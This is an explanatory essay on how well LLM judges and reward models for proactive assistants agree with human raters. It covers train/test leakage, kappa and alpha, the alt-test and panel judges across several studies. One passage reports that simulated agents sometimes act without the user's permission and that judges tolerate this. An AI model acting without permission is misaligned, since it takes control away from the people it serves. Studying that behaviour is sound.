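Long reasons can also reduce the verdict's share of the training loss. If the target text looked like the published example, the verdict would be one of its 98 words of content, and the rest would be reasoning. With every token weighted equally, a model could reduce most of its loss by imitating GPT-4o's style, without getting better at predicting the annotators' verdicts. A team can prevent this by giving the verdict more weight.

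Lu and colleagues' results don't show whether the written reasons helped. A direct test would be to train three judges on the same labels, one with GPT-4o's reasons, one with the annotators' own reasons and one with verdicts only, and compare them on new entries, but they report no such comparison. A scalar model trained on the same yes-or-no labels would be a useful fourth judge. It would also take less compute to run, because it outputs one number while the generative judge writes about a hundred words.

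### Keeping the test entries separate

All these comparisons depend on the test entries being new to the judge. Lu and colleagues split their 1,760 entries at random, probably within each of the four cases, since the published percentages fit a test set with exactly 30 entries from each. But several entries can come from the same event, so a random split can put some of them in the training set and others in the test set. If every event supplied five entries, a test entry would almost certainly have at least one of the other four in the training set. Even with two entries per event, the chance would be about 93%.

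This overlap between training and test data, known as leakage, can raise the test score without making the judge better. Suppose four offers to summarise the programmer's search results are in the training set, all labelled "accepted", and the fifth is in the test set. The judge can get the fifth right by memorising the label that goes with that log. Lu and colleagues made this more likely by keeping the five proposals that were most alike. "Reject all" has a similar effect, because an annotator who chooses it gives all five proposals at that moment the same label.

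A team should keep all the entries from a sequence on the same side of the split, not just all the entries for a single event. Annotators judged proposals after each new event, so if each entry contains the log up to that point, entries for neighbouring events differ by only one log line. In the software search, an entry made after the fifth event would contain five of the six log lines in an entry made after the sixth. Depending on where the team plans to use the judge, it may also need to keep larger groups of sequences together.

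| Keep together | What could otherwise be in both sets | What the test score then estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Event | Near-identical proposals for one moment | Accuracy at new moments, possibly in familiar work |
| Sequence | Logs that differ by a line or two | Accuracy on new stretches of work |
| User | One person's habits, files and programs | Accuracy for new users |
| Scenario | The same kind of job, such as building a payment page | Accuracy on new kinds of work |

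The same problem could affect Li and colleagues' data. They had 230 annotators rate five pairs each, for a total of 1,150 ratings, and 130 of the pairs were each rated by two annotators. Rating 1,130 different pairs, 130 of them twice, would have taken 1,260 ratings, so the 1,130 examples probably include the repeats. If they split the examples at random, most of the repeated pairs in the test portion would also have been in the training portion, sometimes with the opposite label.

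To check an existing split for leakage, a team can find the most similar training entry for each test entry, count the log lines they share, and compare the judge's accuracy on test entries with high and low overlap. The team can also label each test entry by copying the label of its most similar training entry. If copying scores nearly as well as the reward model, the test mostly measures memory. Neither check proves that leakage caused a high score, because familiar situations may also be easier to judge. Retraining with whole sequences held out gives a clearer answer.

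The test set should also not be used to make choices about training. Li and colleagues sensibly kept the version of their model with the lowest loss on evaluation data, but its accuracy on that same data would slightly overstate how well it does on new data. Lu and colleagues chose the number of epochs to avoid overfitting, which means learning the training entries so closely that performance on new ones suffers. They describe a training set and a test set but no third set for choosing the number of epochs. If they used the 120 test entries for this, those entries were no longer a fully independent test.

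Splitting by group leaves fewer independent test cases. If 120 test entries came from 24 events with five similar proposals each, they would give a team little more information than 24 separate cases. With a small data set, it is better to divide the sequences into five groups, train five judges, and test each judge on the group left out of its training, so that every entry is used for testing once. At the scale of Lu and colleagues' reward model, the five runs would take about seven and a half hours on the same eight processors.

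## Measuring agreement with human raters

Lu and colleagues compared their reward model's verdicts on the 120 held-out entries with the majority vote of the three annotators. They report an accuracy of 91.67% and an F1 score of 91.80%, which they describe as consistency with human judgement. How much we can learn about the reward model from either score depends on which entries the model got wrong and which kinds of entry the test contained.

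### The counts behind the percentages

Lu and colleagues' paper doesn't give the counts below. They are reconstructed from its published percentages, assuming that the test set has 30 entries of each case, and they reproduce every figure the paper reports for this judge.

| Case | Majority verdict | Judge agrees | Judge disagrees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed need | Reject the silence | 24 | 6 |
| Correct silence | Accept the silence | 26 | 4 |
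| Accepted proposal | Accept the offer | 30 | 0 |
| Unneeded proposal | Reject the offer | 30 | 0 |

The judge and the annotators both accepted 56 responses (26 silences and 30 offers) and both rejected 54. The judge accepted 6 responses that the annotators rejected (false accepts) and rejected 4 that the annotators accepted (false rejects).

Accuracy is the share of all responses on which the judge and people agree, here (56 + 54) / 120 = 91.67%. Precision is the share of judge-accepted responses that people also accept, 56 / 62 = 90.32%. It matters to a developer who wants to show users only what the judge accepts. Recall is the share of human-accepted responses that the judge also accepts, 56 / 60 = 93.33%. It matters to a developer who worries about throwing away good responses.

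F1 combines precision and recall into one number, their harmonic mean, which stays low if either of them is low. In terms of counts,

F1 = 2 × true accepts / (2 × true accepts + false accepts + false rejects) = 112 / 122 = 91.80%.

F1 doesn't directly count the 54 correct rejections, even though a judge of proactiveness has to reject bad offers and bad silences.

As a judge, GPT-4o accepted 119 of the 120 responses, including all 30 unneeded proposals and 29 of the 30 missed needs. Its accuracy was 50.83%, about chance, but its F1 was 67.04%. That F1 can make GPT-4o look like a mediocre judge, even though accepting every response would score 66.67%. When rejections are counted as the positive class, GPT-4o's F1 drops to 3.3%, while the reward model's barely changes, from about 92% to 91.5%.

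The table gives results for every model Lu and colleagues tested. The last two rows and the last column are calculated from the reconstructed counts.

| | Reward model | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini | Llama-3.1-70B | Llama-3.1-8B | Accepts everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missed needs, correct out of 30 | 24 | 1 | 17 | 10 | 24 | 0 |
| Correct silences, correct out of 30 | 26 | 30 | 17 | 25 | 9 | 30 |
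| Accepted proposals, correct out of 30 | 30 | 30 | 26 | 30 | 29 | 30 |
| Unneeded proposals, correct out of 30 | 30 | 0 | 10 | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| Accuracy | 91.67% | 50.83% | 58.33% | 55.83% | 55.00% | 50.00% |
| Precision | 90.32% | 50.42% | 56.58% | 53.40% | 54.29% | 50.00% |
| Recall | 93.33% | 100.00% | 71.67% | 91.67% | 63.33% | 100.00% |
| F1 | 91.80% | 67.04% | 63.24% | 67.48% | 58.46% | 66.67% |
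| Cohen's kappa | 0.83 | 0.02 | 0.17 | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.00 |
| Krippendorff's alpha | 0.83 | −0.29 | 0.16 | −0.01 | 0.10 | −0.33 |

GPT-4o-mini has the highest accuracy of the untrained models, but its F1 is lower than that of a program that accepts everything. Llama-3.1-70B has the highest F1 of the untrained models.

Lu and colleagues trained their judge from Llama-3.1-8B, so that model's column shows what the training changed. Both versions caught 24 of the 30 missed needs. But the untrained version behaved as if users usually needed help. It rejected 45 of the 60 silences, including 21 of the 30 correct ones, and accepted 55 of the 60 offers. Training raised the number of correct silences the judge recognised from 9 to 26, and the number of unneeded offers it rejected from 4 to all 30.

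### Agreement beyond chance

Two raters who each accept half of everything at random will agree half the time. Cohen's kappa subtracts this kind of agreement:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e).

Here p_o is the observed agreement and p_e is the agreement expected if each rater kept their own acceptance rate but gave verdicts at random. In Lu and colleagues' test, the annotators accepted exactly half of the responses, so p_e is 0.5 for every judge and kappa equals 2 × accuracy − 1. Kappa is therefore 0.83 for the reward model and 0.02 for GPT-4o.

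The relation between accuracy and kappa changes when people accept far more or far fewer than half of the responses. Suppose people accepted 95%, and the judge made errors at the same rates as in this test, accepting 93.3% of what people accept and rejecting 90% of what they reject. Its accuracy would rise slightly, to 93.2%, but its kappa would fall to 0.54. A judge that accepted everything would be more accurate, at 95%. Kappas from data sets with different base rates therefore can't be compared directly.

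Weighted kappa is for ratings that have an order, such as a usefulness score from 1 to 5, where a near miss should cost less than a large one. It is

κ_w = 1 − Σ(w × o) / Σ(w × e),

where o is the observed share of entries with a given pair of ratings, e is the share expected by chance, and w is the penalty for that pair, often the squared distance between the two ratings. With only "accept" and "reject", every disagreement has the same penalty and weighted kappa equals ordinary kappa. But suppose the reward model could also answer "maybe", and had done so on each of its ten errors. Ordinary kappa would treat every "maybe" as a full disagreement and come to 0.85. Under squared distances a "maybe" costs a quarter as much as the opposite verdict, and weighted kappa comes to 0.96. Which of the two is fairer depends on what a "maybe" would lead the agent to do.

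Krippendorff's alpha works with any number of raters, with missing ratings, and with ordered or unordered labels. Its formula is α = 1 − D_o / D_e, where D_o is the observed rate of disagreement and D_e is the rate expected between two ratings drawn at random from all raters' pooled ratings.

The pooling explains why GPT-4o scores −0.29 on alpha and 0.02 on kappa. The annotators accepted 60 responses and GPT-4o accepted 119, so the pool holds 179 acceptances and 61 rejections. Two verdicts drawn at random from the pool would differ 38% of the time, but GPT-4o and the annotators differed on 49% of entries, so alpha is negative. Kappa measures whether their verdicts match more often than chance would produce, given how often each accepts responses. Alpha also counts the difference in acceptance rates as disagreement, so it better measures whether a judge's verdicts are interchangeable with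 people's.

### How precise the figures are

With 120 entries, the 95% confidence interval for the reward model's accuracy is about 85% to 95%, using Wilson's method, which works well for small samples and for shares near 100%. The corresponding range for kappa is 0.71 to 0.91. GPT-4o-mini, the most accurate untrained model, has an accuracy interval of 49% to 67%, so chance doesn't explain the reward model's lead on this kind of entry.

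The results for each type of case are much less certain. Catching 24 of 30 missed needs is compatible with a true rate of about 63% to 90%. Rejecting all 30 unneeded proposals is compatible with a true rate as low as 89%, so the published "100%" doesn't mean the judge never accepts an unwanted interruption.

These intervals assume that the entries are independent, but several entries may come from the same moment. If the 120 entries were only as informative as 24 independent ones, the interval for accuracy would widen to about 74% to 98%. Overlap between the training and test sets would shift the estimate itself upwards.

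### All ten errors concern silence

The judge got all 60 offers right and 50 of the 60 silences. If its ten errors had fallen on entries at random, all ten would have landed on silences about 1 time in 1,500, so it seems to be worse at judging silence, at least on entries like these. On silences alone, its accuracy is 83%, with an interval of 72% to 91%, and its kappa is 0.67.

This is probably because an offer gives the judge something to evaluate. If an agent offers to summarise the programmer's search results, the judge can compare the summary with what she searched for. But the judge has only the log to go on when the agent says nothing, and must work out whether there was anything useful to offer, which is most of the agent's task. The labels for silences may also be noisier, since annotators had to make the same guess.

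This weakness matters because a well-behaved agent stays silent most of the time. On the test set, the judge rejected 28 silences, and 24 of those rejections (86%) were correct. But users needed help in half of the test set's silences, which is probably far more often than in ordinary use. If they needed help in a quarter of silences, the same error rates would make only two thirds of the judge's rejections correct.

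### A test without wrong proposals

The perfect score on offers has a more serious limitation. By Lu and colleagues' definitions, the user needed help and accepted the offer in 30 of the test's 60 offers, and needed no help in the other 30. The test seems to contain no wrong proposals, where the user needs help but the agent offers the wrong kind.

Without wrong proposals, the right verdict depends only on whether the user needed help and whether the agent offered any. It is "accept" if the two match and "reject" otherwise. A judge given both facts could score 120 out of 120 without reading any of the offers. It would accept both an offer to summarise the programmer's OAuth results and an offer to tidy her bookmarks, because she needed help and the agent offered some.

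The real judge has to infer from the log whether the user needs help. A high score shows that it can do this fairly well, but not that it can tell a good offer from a bad one made at the same moment. That is the ability people would most want from the judge when comparing two agents that both speak at the right time.

The judge made no errors on offers and ten on silences, which is some indirect evidence that it uses the content of the offers. If it had inferred need from the log alone, it should have made about as many errors on each. But the judge could have used the wording without checking whether the offer suited the user. The offers that annotators rejected may be vaguer, and a judge can learn to reject vague wording whatever the moment. It could also have made fewer errors on offers because the training set contained near-copies of the test offers, or because the need for help was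 more obvious at the moments selected for offers.

Lu and colleagues write that the untrained models tended to accept help even when it was very abstract or unrelated to what the user was doing. Those are faults in what the agent offered, not in its decision to speak, so some of the 30 "unneeded" proposals may have been wrong proposals that were mislabeled.

The absence of wrong proposals is inferred from the published definitions, but it can be checked in the data. *Data Overview*, the guide to the project's released files, lists the reward model's test set as a separate file, test_data.jsonl. If its records look like the sample in the paper, each one gives the proposal, whether the annotators accepted it ("valid"), whether the user needed help ("help_needed"), the three votes and the name of the case. A wrong proposal would be a record with a non-empty proposal, "valid" set to false and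 "help_needed" set to true. If the file has none, the inference is correct according to the labels. If it has several, the judge's perfect score on offers is better evidence than the definitions suggest.

According to *Data Overview*, the script that turns the raw annotations into training and test files also filters them. Reading the script would show whether it removed wrong proposals. Someone would also have to read the logs behind the records with "help_needed" set to false to find users who wanted some other help, because "reject all" had two meanings.

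A team could also test the judge directly, without new annotations, by attaching each of the 30 accepted proposals to the log of a different entry in which the user also needed help. The programmer with the OAuth search would then get an offer to compare loungewear prices. She still needs help and the agent still offers it, but the offer is now wrong. A person would first have to remove any swapped pairs that happen to fit. The judge should reject nearly all of the rest if it evaluates the content of the offers, but would accept them if it only infers whether the user needs help. The released model is in YancyLee's repository, so the test would take about an afternoon.

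Swapped offers are easy to reject, though, because they are unrelated to what the user is doing. The annotations already include harder cases, in which annotators accepted some of the five proposals but not others. A test using only these cases would directly measure whether the judge agrees with people about which help to offer.

### What a person would score

It is hard to say whether 91.67% is a good result for a judge without knowing what a person would score on the same task. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) points out that individual annotators also disagree with the majority vote, so even a person wouldn't get a perfect score against it.

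Lu and colleagues report a figure for their annotators that is, possibly by coincidence, again 91.67%. They call it an agreement ratio, and in the preprint also a consistency rate, but they don't explain in either version how they calculated it. At least three calculations are plausible, and each gives a whole number of entries on which the annotators split two to one.

| What 91.67% could be | Entries with a split vote | One annotator agrees with the majority | Two annotators agree with each other | The judge agrees with one annotator |
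|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of entries on which all three agree | 10 | 97.2% | 94.4% | 88.9–94.4% |
| Share of pairs of annotators who agree | 15 | 95.8% | 91.7% | 87.5–93.1% |
| Share of votes that match the majority | 30 | 91.7% | 83.3% | 83.3–88.9% |

The last column is a range because the paper does not report whether the judge's ten errors fell on split entries or unanimous ones. A wrong judgment still matches one of the three annotators if the entry was split, but none if it was unanimous.

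The fair comparison is between the last two columns, to see whether the judge agrees with an annotator as often as another annotator would. The result depends on what the 91.67% figure measures. If it is the share of entries on which the annotators were unanimous, the judge can at best equal a person and may be clearly worse. If it is the share of individual votes that matched the majority, the judge is at least as good as a person and may be better. Lu and colleagues also use "agreement ratio" for the match between a model and the majority vote, which slightly favours the calculation based on individual votes. The sample record includes the three votes, so anyone with the test file could check this in a few minutes.

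The annotators' figure is a standard of comparison that a good judge can exceed, because the majority vote averages out some of the errors of single annotators. A judge that always predicted the majority vote would score 100% on Lu and colleagues' test, and it would agree with individual annotators more often than they agree with each other. In *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025) prove that predicting the majority vote is optimal by their measure for this kind of label.

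### Testing whether a judge can replace an annotator

Calderon and colleagues object that the usual statistics don't settle whether a judge can replace human annotators. It's unclear, for example, whether an F1 of 0.6 is high enough. Their alternative annotator test, or alt-test, compares the judge with each annotator in turn and gives a yes-or-no answer.

Suppose Ana rejects the offer to summarise the OAuth results, while Ben, Carla and the judge accept it. The test first sets Ana aside and measures how well she and the judge each match Ben and Carla. The judge matches both and Ana matches neither, so the judge does better on this entry. The test then sets Ben aside. He and the judge gave the same verdict, so they tie, and a tie counts for both.

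Repeating this over all entries gives two shares for each annotator j: ρ_f, the share on which the judge does at least as well as the annotator, and ρ_h, the share on which the annotator does at least as well as the judge. A statistical test then checks whether

ρ_f > ρ_h − ε.

The margin ε allows the judge to be slightly worse than a human annotator because it is much cheaper. Calderon and colleagues used 0.1 for crowd workers, 0.15 for skilled annotators and 0.2 for experts. After a correction for running several tests at once, the judge passes if it wins against at least half of the annotators. The procedure needs at least three annotators and, in most cases, 50 to 100 entries.

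The results can differ sharply from what raw accuracy suggests. In one of Calderon and colleagues' data sets, annotators chose among 16 types of relation between two words. Gemini 1.5 Pro matched the majority on only 39% of items but passed, because the annotators agreed with each other on just 33%. In another data set, where experts compared pairs of chatbot conversations, GPT-4o failed even though it matched the majority on 68% of items.

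Lu and colleagues don't report this test, but their counts limit its possible results. With accept-or-reject labels and three annotators, an annotator can beat the judge only on an entry where all three annotators agree and the judge disagrees with them. The reward model did this on at most ten of the 120 entries, so ρ_f is at least 110 / 120, or 0.92, for every annotator. With the margin of 0.15, which seems right for computer science students, the reward model would pass regardless of which entries it got wrong. GPT-4o would fail under all three readings of the annotators' figure.

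A judge could pass on the whole test set and still fail on silences. If all ten errors contradicted unanimous panels, annotators would beat the judge on 10 of the 60 silences, or 17%. That exceeds the margin unless the judge also beat the annotators on some of the other silences. Calderon and colleagues found similar differences within single tasks. On images of skin lesions, all the models they tested passed on features related to colour but did poorly on shape. A judge of proactiveness therefore needs separate tests for silences and offers.

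Running the alt-test requires knowing who gave each label, and Omar and colleagues note that its design assumes the same people label every item. The annotation tool that Lu and colleagues released assigns each annotator an identifier, but the sample record in their paper contains only three anonymous votes. Omar and colleagues designed AltRA-Test for data like this. It repeatedly draws a random sample of entries, with three human votes for each, and calculates Krippendorff's alpha. It then replaces one vote per entry with the judge's verdict and calculates alpha again. If R_h is the alpha of the human panel and R_m that of the mixed panel, the judge passes when

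R_m − R_h + 0.1 × (1 − R_h) > 0

in at least 95% of the samples. In words, swapping one person for the judge may increase disagreement by no more than a tenth.

Since the allowance shrinks as people agree more, AltRA-Test can be much stricter than the alt-test. Suppose Lu and colleagues' annotators were unanimous on 110 entries and the judge's ten errors were all among those. Replacing one annotator with the judge would lower alpha from about 0.89 to 0.82, a drop of 0.07 when the allowed drop is 0.01. The judge would fail AltRA-Test but pass the alt-test with a margin of 0.15, on the same verdicts. A team has to choose the margin by deciding how much worse than a person the judge can be, preferably before it sees the results.

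Omar and colleagues checked their procedure on simulated labels with known answers. A model that was more accurate than the simulated people passed 88% of the time with 100 items and 98% with 200. Less accurate models passed less than 5% of the time. They also checked the procedure on an image data set with known answers, where 8 of the 9 combinations of model and prompt that were at least as accurate as people passed, and none of the 36 less accurate ones did. Across 20 real data sets, models passed in 71 of 201 pairings of model and data set, or 95 if each model could use its best prompt. These results don't concern proactiveness, but they suggest that replacing people with a model is often unjustified and has to be tested for each task.

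A pass is also less informative when people hardly agree with each other, because there is little agreement for a judge to preserve. In the simulations, even a model that answered at random began to pass once human alpha fell below 0.1, so Omar and colleagues recommend the test only where alpha is at least 0.2. The test also can't detect errors that the judge shares with its annotators. If students who label logs for a reward rate offers more favorably than people who are busy working, a judge that learned to rate them just as favorably will pass.

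In another simulation, the annotators belonged to two groups with different views, and a model that agreed with the larger group usually passed. People also differ in how they feel about interruptions, so a judge could likewise pass by matching the views of those who like frequent offers while being wrong for most of those who don't. Omar and colleagues suggest running the test within each group, which requires at least three votes per entry from every group.

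All of this takes more data than Lu and colleagues' 120 entries. Omar and colleagues simulated items with four possible labels and six votes each, and found that yes-or-no labels and fewer votes require more items. To test whether its judge can replace a person in judging silence, a team should probably plan for at least 200 silences and a similar number of offers, including plenty of wrong ones.

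## Prompted judges and how well they match people

A prompted judge doesn't need human labels for training, but checking whether it agrees with people still requires some. *PRISM*, ProactBench and Proactivity-Gym (the simulated test environment of Oh and colleagues) all use prompted general models as judges, whereas Lu and colleagues trained one.

One reason to use a prompted judge is that it costs less than human raters. Harfi and colleagues paid people about $22 to rate 17 replies, or $1.30 per rating. They estimate that testing 16 models on ProactBench costs $300 to $500 in fees for hosted models. Those fees cover about 10,000 verdicts from GPT-5.4 and most of the replies, so each verdict costs at most 3 to 5 cents. The other reason is that, with new instructions, the same model can judge a log of clicks, a reply in a conversation or a week of an agent's behaviour, whereas Lu and colleagues'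 reward model was trained only to judge proposals made from an activity log.

### A vote of three models

*PRISM* uses a panel of DeepSeek-R1, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet as its judge. The panel decides by majority vote whether the user needs help and would probably accept it. To check the panel, the researchers had seven volunteers, including students of programming, marketing and business, label 229 events from ProactiveBench. The panel agreed with the volunteers' majority label on 89.1% of the events, with a kappa of 0.71.

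Together, these two figures imply that chance would produce 62% agreement. If the panel chose each label at about the same rate as the volunteers, then one label applied to roughly three quarters of the events, and a program that always gave that label would have scored about 75%. If the labels had been evenly split, 89.1% agreement would have meant a kappa of 0.78. Because the sample is small, the true kappa could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.60 to 0.82.

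The study may test only part of the panel's job, because the researchers describe the volunteers' task as annotating intervention needs. If the volunteers labelled only need, the 89.1% doesn't show whether the panel can predict which offers a user would accept, for example that the programmer would accept a summary of her OAuth results but not help with her bookmarks. The researchers also don't report how often the volunteers agreed with each other, so we can't compare the panel with a person.

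The researchers repeated the check with two other panels. A panel of GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash matched the volunteers on 90.8% of events, and a panel of three open models (DeepSeek-R1, Kimi-K2 and Llama-3-70B) matched them on 89.1%. These two panels agreed with each other 91.2% of the time, which the researchers take as evidence that the results don't depend on the biases of one model family.

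But the panels share many errors. The first panel differed from the volunteers on 21 events and the second on 25, yet the panels differed from each other on only 20, so both must have differed from the volunteers on the same 13 events. If their errors were unrelated, they would have coincided on about 2. Some of the 13 may be close calls that the volunteers could have decided either way. Others may come from a bias that all these models share, which adding another model to the panel wouldn't correct.

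There may also have been fewer panels than the paper describes. The main panel and the open panel share only DeepSeek-R1, yet the paper reports the same agreement and kappa for both. It also reports the same F1 scores, to two decimals, for the two agents that both panels evaluated. Perhaps the main results come from the open panel, or someone copied one set of figures into both places.

People also evaluated those two agents, DeepSeek-R1 and *PRISM*'s own agent, a smaller model trained on DeepSeek-R1's answers. People put *PRISM*'s agent ahead by 2.8 points of F1, and the main panel put it ahead by 3.3. People found a higher false-alarm rate than the panel did, by about 2 percentage points for one agent and 3 for the other. The panel therefore seems slightly too lenient, but about equally so for both agents, which preserves their order. This is weak evidence about rankings in general, because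 guessing would order two agents correctly half the time.

### A marking scheme written before the reply

Harfi and colleagues narrow the judge's task by fixing the marking scheme before the tested model replies. In one conversation, a user asks what usually goes into a design review package for a small street project. She mentions that her notes on drainage and on clashes in the building plans are unfinished because the coordinator is away this week. GPT-5.4 marks the coming reply as one that will count and writes the criteria for a pass, partial credit or a fail. The user's unstated problem is that nobody is responsible for the unfinished notes, which puts the schedule at risk.

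Qwen3.5-397B passed. It suggested labelling the drawings as preliminary, keeping a log of known issues and warning the client that the timeline might need a buffer. GPT-5.5 got partial credit. It also suggested a log of open issues, but otherwise mostly returned the checklist the user had asked for.

Writing the scheme first matters because a judge that has already seen a fluent reply can find a reason to approve of it. Without a scheme, GPT-4o approved of almost everything on Lu and colleagues' test. A scheme written in advance prevents the judge from adjusting its standard to the reply and holds all 16 models to the same standard. But GPT-5.4 may misjudge what the user needs, and a useful reply that the scheme doesn't allow for could then lose marks. Harfi and colleagues reduce this risk by having the scheme state a principle instead of a required answer.

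The judge must also give a reason for each score and quote the words in the reply that support it. A program can check that the quoted words appear in the reply. A similar check against the activity log could have caught the reward model's mistaken claim that a user had switched between applications. Quotations are less useful when a reply fails, because the problem is usually something missing. If the agent stays silent, the judge has no reply to quote, but it could quote the log instead.

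A similar procedure could work for agents that watch a computer. Before seeing the agent's response, the judge would read the programmer's log and write down whether she needs help and what kinds of help would be worth offering. It would then compare the response with these notes. If the agent stayed silent, that silence couldn't influence the judge's decision about whether she needed help.

### GPT-5.4 against paid raters

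To check GPT-5.4's verdicts, Harfi and colleagues selected 60 replies, with equal numbers from each of five models and each of three stages of a conversation. The judge had marked nearly equal numbers of them as pass, partial and fail. The researchers recruited paid raters through the website Prolific and showed them the conversation, the reply and the marking scheme, but not the judge's score. After one exclusion, 17 raters and 258 ratings remained.

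The raters agreed with each other fairly well (alpha 0.69, 95% interval 0.60 to 0.76). The table compares the raters' majority verdict with the judge's for the 45 replies that had at least three ratings.

| Raters' majority | Judge: fail | Judge: partial | Judge: pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fail | 8 | 2 | 0 |
| Partial | 1 | 6 | 3 |
| Pass | 3 | 7 | 15 |

The judge and the people give the same verdict on 29 of the 45 replies (64%) and are at most one step apart on 42. Quadratically weighted kappa is 0.59, but its interval runs from 0.34 to 0.79, so the agreement could be anywhere from mediocre to very good. The three replies that people passed and the judge failed account for nearly half of the weighted disagreement.

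Harfi and colleagues see no systematic bias in the disagreements. The human majority was more lenient than the judge on 11 replies and harsher on 5, and chance would produce a split at least that uneven about one time in five. But people passed 25 of the 45 replies (56%), while the judge passed 18 (40%), so ProactBench's pass rates could differ widely from the share of replies that people would pass.

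We can also compare the judge with a typical rater, by looking at how well each agrees with other individuals.

| Stage of the conversation | Raters with each other (alpha) | Judge with single ratings (weighted kappa) | Judge with the majority (weighted kappa) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early, one clue to a need | 0.60 | 0.39 | 0.40 |
| Middle, several clues to combine | 0.61 | 0.48 | 0.51 |
| After the user has finished the task | 0.69 | 0.62 | 0.79 |
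| All stages | 0.69 | 0.50 | 0.59 |

GPT-5.4 seems to be a worse rater than a person early in a conversation and nearly as good once the task is over. This comparison needs some caution, because alpha and kappa are not quite the same measure and the majority figures for the first two stages are based on 13 or 14 replies each. The pattern is plausible, because early on GPT-5.4 and the human rater have to agree on what a single remark implied, while a reply after the task only has to add something useful that draws on an earlier detail. Harfi and colleagues claim that GPT-5.4 is good enough for comparing models' overall pass rates, but not that it can replace a person.

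### The rater who disagreed with the judge

Harfi and colleagues decided in advance to exclude any rater whose weighted kappa with the judge was below 0.10 over at least five ratings, and one rater met this criterion. The study measured how well people agree with the judge, so excluding someone for disagreeing with it biases the measured agreement upwards. Setting the rule in advance stopped the researchers from picking a convenient one later, but it doesn't remove this bias.

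Excluding one person's 17 ratings changed the published kappa between the judge and single ratings only slightly, from 0.48 to 0.50. Excluding one person would matter more in a study with three or four raters, where each supplies a large share of the labels.

The excluded rater may have clicked at random, but someone who thinks unrequested advice deserves no credit could also have met the exclusion criterion, and the study should count that opinion. A team can instead use rules that don't depend on the judge's decisions, such as excluding raters who contradict themselves on repeated items or finish implausibly fast.

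The raters applied a marking scheme that GPT-5.4 had written, so they could agree with its verdicts without wanting the kind of help it rewards. In a second study, Harfi and colleagues tested whether people want that help, using messages in which the user had finished the task. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered each message twice, once normally and once with the marking scheme in its instructions. Leaving out ties, people preferred the reply written with the scheme in 80% of 144 comparisons (interval 74% to 86%).

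This is good evidence that people like the extra help when they compare the two replies. But they had to pick the reply that was "more helpful and proactive", which favours whichever reply does more. They were also reading someone else's conversation, so the extra suggestion didn't delay them. The study can't show how often users who have just signed off would rather the assistant added nothing.

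### Checking a reply against a known answer

*ProMemAgent* (Xu, He and colleagues, 2026) leaves even less for the judge to decide. It tests whether an agent can remember something the user will need to do and bring it up at the right time. For example, a user runs out of oat milk and passes a grocery store some days later. Each scenario has four versions. The agent should speak in one and stay silent in the other three, where the user can't act on the need now, has already dealt with it, or never had it.

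The people and models that write the scenarios therefore determine whether the user needs help. When the agent should stay silent, a program can score it by checking whether it spoke, except when the user has already dealt with the need. If the agent speaks in that case, GPT-5-mini classifies the reply as a sensible follow-up or a pointless reminder. When the agent should speak, GPT-5-mini receives the intended reminder and checks whether the agent's reply refers to the same action.

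Xu and colleagues checked GPT-5-mini's judgments by having two annotators judge 100 replies, 20 from each of five kinds of system. GPT-5-mini agreed with one annotator 95.7% of the time and with the other 94.8%, an average of 95.3%. The annotators agreed with each other 93.9% of the time.

None of these percentages is possible with 100 judgements, but they all fit 115. Some scenarios contain several needs, so the annotators probably judged 115 needs across the 100 replies. If so, GPT-5-mini disagreed with both annotators on only 2 needs, while the first annotator disagreed with the other two judges on 3 and the second annotator on 4. GPT-5-mini seems as reliable as a person on this narrow question.

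A second judge, GPT-5.6 Luna, agreed with the first annotator 89.6% of the time and with the second 95.7%. Xu and colleagues found it was stricter, and most disagreements were over replies that it rejected and the others accepted. In the reconstructed counts, it agreed with the second annotator in all 7 cases where the two annotators disagreed, so the second annotator shared some of its apparent strictness.

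Xu and colleagues report no kappa, and it can't be calculated from the agreement figures without the share of replies that matched. If half of them did, 95.3% agreement would mean a kappa of about 0.91. If nine in ten replies received the same verdict, kappa would be about 0.74. All 100 replies contained an offer of help, so the check also doesn't cover cases where the model stayed silent.

GPT-5-mini's agreement is high mostly because the benchmark already specifies the intended reminder. The model only has to recognise that a suggestion to pick up oat milk matches that reminder, whereas Lu and colleagues' judge does something closer to working out whether the user would want a reminder in the middle of a phone call.

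### Ratings without a known answer

In Proactivity-Gym, Oh and colleagues run agents through scenarios of seven to ten simulated days. Each simulated user has a preference for how far the agent should go on each task, which the researchers can compare with the agent's behaviour. They have no such reference for how much the user should trust the agent, so they average ratings from 1 to 5 given by Qwen3.8-27B and Gemini 3.8 Flash.

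Averaging reduces errors that only one judge makes, but it can hide disagreement, because ratings of 3 and 5 have the same average as two ratings of 4. If one of two judges always rates a point higher, every agent's average rises by half a point and their order stays the same. Rankings can therefore be more reliable than the scores they are based on. When Harfi and colleagues replaced GPT-5.4 with other judges, the ranking of the models changed less than the individual verdicts.

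Averaging the two judges' ratings doesn't correct an error that both make. Oh and colleagues conclude that their judges are too tolerant of agents that act without permission, since such actions sharply reduced trust among the human participants. That is probably right, but the judges rated runs by real agents while the participants rated scripted logs, which could explain part of the difference. A stricter comparison would give the judges the same scripted logs and check whether their ratings fall as much after a misstep as people's did.

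### Why the agreement figures can't be ranked

The published agreement rates range from 64% to 95%, but they measure different things.

| Study | Judge | What the judge decides | Sample | Human labels | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lu and colleagues | Trained 8-billion-parameter model | Accept or reject an offer or a silence | 120 entries, half of them acceptable | Majority of three annotators | 91.7%, kappa 0.83 |
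| *PRISM* | Vote of three models | Whether the agent should step in | 229 events, perhaps three quarters with the same label | Majority vote among seven volunteers | 89.1%, kappa 0.71 |
| Harfi and colleagues | GPT-5.4 | Pass, partial or fail under a given scheme | 45 replies, balanced by the judge's own verdicts | Majority of at least three paid raters | 64.4%, weighted kappa 0.59 |
| Xu and colleagues | GPT-5-mini | Whether a reply matches a known answer | 100 replies that all offer help | Two annotators, compared separately | 95.3% on average |

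The number of possible verdicts alone can account for much of the difference, because agreement is easier with fewer options. GPT-5.4 matched the raters on 64% of replies when it could choose between pass, partial and fail. The same verdicts match on 71% of replies if we count partial credit as a fail, and on 87% if we count it as a pass, which is close to the figure for *PRISM*'s panel.

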